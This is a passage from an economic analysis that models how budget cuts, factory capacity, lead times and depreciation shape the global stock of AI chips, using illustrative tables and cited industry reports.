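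In the last two rows, new factories provide enough capacity to serve everybody, so the same 20 percent cut reduces additions by the full 20 percent and the stock by 15 percent. The extra capacity has not harmed AI developers, because the world still has slightly more compute than it would have had without the new factories (520 against 506). The loss falls on whoever paid for the factories, which now run at 80 percent of capacity. If sites could power only 349 units, however, the new factories would add nothing, and the shortage of power would hide the cut, as the shortage of factories did before.

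In the sketch, the danger to finance comes when the shortage ends. The trade publication SiliconANGLE similarly predicts that the real industry's bubble will pop if scarcity ends before utilisation and cash flow catch up. With large new memory and wafer factories due around 2028, lenders could weaken well before this shows in chip deliveries.

The amount of spare money buyers have is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion. It concluded that finance was unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Apollo (2026) reported that rentable chips were effectively sold out in June and that rents for older ones were rising too, which also points to unmet demand. But Apollo's funds led the largest of the Anthropic loans, so it has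 a financial interest in reporting strong demand.

Some of that spare money depends on the suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that Anthropic's chips required. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 percent interest and the unguaranteed part pays 8.5 percent. Lenders on the unguaranteed part are also repaid last, so Broadcom's guarantee explains only some of the difference in rates. If a slump made such guarantees less credible, buyers' budgets would fall at the same time as suppliers' sales.

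The queue may also contain inflated orders, as Gad Allon's *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom* describes for AI chips. Suppose orders exceed supply by 30 percent, but customers would pay for only 10 percent more than supply. Then a 9 percent budget cut is enough to use up the queue, whereas it would take a 23 percent cut if customers would pay for everything they ordered.

A shortage can also make a later shock larger. BIS's *Progress and peril*, a chapter of its 2026 annual report, warns that companies may respond to bottlenecks by signing long contracts for future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected. Suppose the buyers in the sketch had already contracted for all 349 units when their budgets fell by 40 percent. The factories would stay full, but the buyers would owe money for 77 units that they could not afford.

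### When money returns before the factories

Chipmakers also react to a slump, but the effect takes years to appear. Suppose new capacity takes two years to build. Chipmakers normally expand capacity 2.25-fold a year, but, as in the chip-cycle example, they order nothing new in a year when some of it is idle. Budgets fall by 40 percent in year 2 and return to their old path in year 3.

| Year | Buyers can afford | Factories can make | Added | Stock at end | Compared with baseline |
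|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | 349 | 272 | 430 | −15% |
| 3 | 1,020 | 785 | 785 | 1,085 | −5% |
| 4 | 2,295 | 785 | 785 | 1,544 | −40% |
| 5 | 5,164 | 1,766 | 1,766 | 2,847 | −51% |

In year 3 the damage seems to be nearly over, because the factories that manufacturers ordered before the slump open on time. The larger loss comes in year 4. Buyers' funding recovered a year earlier, but the capacity they want is missing because nobody ordered it in year 2. An observer in year 4 would see a severe chip shortage but no sign that an earlier lack of money had caused it.

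From then on, capacity stays a year behind its old path, and the gap in the stock approaches 56 percent. Manufacturers could close the gap only by growing faster than before. If they tripled their capacity each year after year 4, they would catch up in year 7.

Gad Allon reports a simulation by Fransoo and colleagues in which orders and deliveries of AI chips also swing out of phase. Leng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Bullwhip*, trace such swings to the time production takes, which forces suppliers to act on the demand they expect later. In the sketch, these expectations matter more than the slump itself:

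- If manufacturers recognise that the slump will last one year and keep ordering, the stock in year 4 is less than 2 percent below the baseline.
- If they reduce their planned capacity for year 4 by 22 percent, the share standing idle in year 2, and then return to the original plan, it is 17 percent below.
- If they order nothing, it is 40 percent below.

The milder 20 percent budget cut would leave no capacity idle, so manufacturers who look only at their own factories would not cancel anything. Manufacturers who also study their customers' finances, as TSMC does, might notice the shorter queue and build less. The cut could then reduce the supply of chips two years later, even though the shortage had hidden it completely.

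### Which results survive other assumptions

Depreciation matters surprisingly little in the first year. The following results use different rates, with additions adjusted so that the baseline still grows 2.25-fold:

| Shock in year 2 | 10% lost a year | 30% lost a year | 50% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions cut by 20% | −12% | −14% | −16% |
| Flat additions | −33% | −38% | −43% |
| No additions | −60% | −69% | −78% |

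The rate becomes important if deliveries stop for long. After three years without deliveries, the lowest rate leaves 73 percent of the original stock, the middle one 34 percent and the highest 13 percent. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) adds that telecoms equipment gave new competitors a cheap start after 2001, but that chips from an AI bust would lose their usefulness too soon to do the same.

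A constant retirement rate also gets the timing wrong. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, which is short compared with how long developers have used leading chips. If every chip lasted exactly three years, only 12 percent would retire in the first year after deliveries stopped, because the stock has been growing so fast that most chips would still be new. By the end of the second year 39 percent would have retired, and by the end of the third all of them would have. A short interruption would then do less harm than the sketch suggests, and a long one would do much more.

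The result for a financial shock depends almost entirely on slack, meaning how many more chips buyers can afford than factories can make:

| Slack | Budget cut that uses it up | Stock after a 20% cut | Stock after a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −14% | −28% |
| 10% | 9% | −8% | −23% |
| 30% | 23% | No change | −15% |
| 60% | 38% | No change | −3% |

Surplus money among buyers does not protect the stock against a loss of factories. If factory output falls by 20 percent, the stock ends up 14 percent lower whether buyers have 10 percent or 60 percent more money than they need.

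Lead time determines when the second, larger loss arrives but hardly affects its size. The stock is 43 percent below the baseline in year 3 with a one-year lead time, and 38 percent below in year 6 with a four-year lead time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, so cancellations in one bad year could cause a shortage years later. The result depends on manufacturers cancelling orders and being unable to catch up quickly afterwards.

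### Prices, probabilities and rivals

The sketch has no prices, so buyers with spare money wait. In a real shortage they would bid up the price until their budgets only just covered the available chips. A 20 percent budget cut would then lower the price by 20 percent and leave the quantity unchanged. Deliveries would fall only when the price no longer covered the sellers' running costs. If those costs were half the market price, sellers could absorb a budget cut of up to 50 percent, far more than the 23 percent in the sketch. But lower prices would reduce the profits that pay for new factories, so deliveries might fall later instead.

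The sketch also leaves out how likely each shock is, which can matter more than its size. If a complete stop had a 5 percent chance and a 40 percent budget cut had a 25 percent chance, the expected losses in the first year would be about 3 and 4 percent of the stock, respectively. These probabilities are invented, and doubling the first would give the complete stop the larger expected loss. Published models also rely on guesses. Wachter and Wachter give a further jump in AI productivity a 50 percent chance in each of two years because they regard the outcome as maximally uncertain.

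The model treats all buyers as one budget, so it leaves out the rivalry in *The AI investment race*. A company that fears falling behind may keep buying chips when its finances no longer justify it, which would delay a slump but deepen it. In a shortage, a competitor may take the chips that a weakened company gives up, so total purchases can stay the same while the leading developer changes.

The total stock is also a poor measure of what the leading developers can use. Epoch AI found that these developers use only part of the world's AI compute and have been increasing their share. Suppose they use a fifth of the baseline stock in year 2, or about 101 units. After a complete stop, the world would have 158 units left, and the developers would need 64 percent of those to use as much as they had planned. They could get that share only by outbidding or buying out the other owners, whose chips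 would have become much more valuable.
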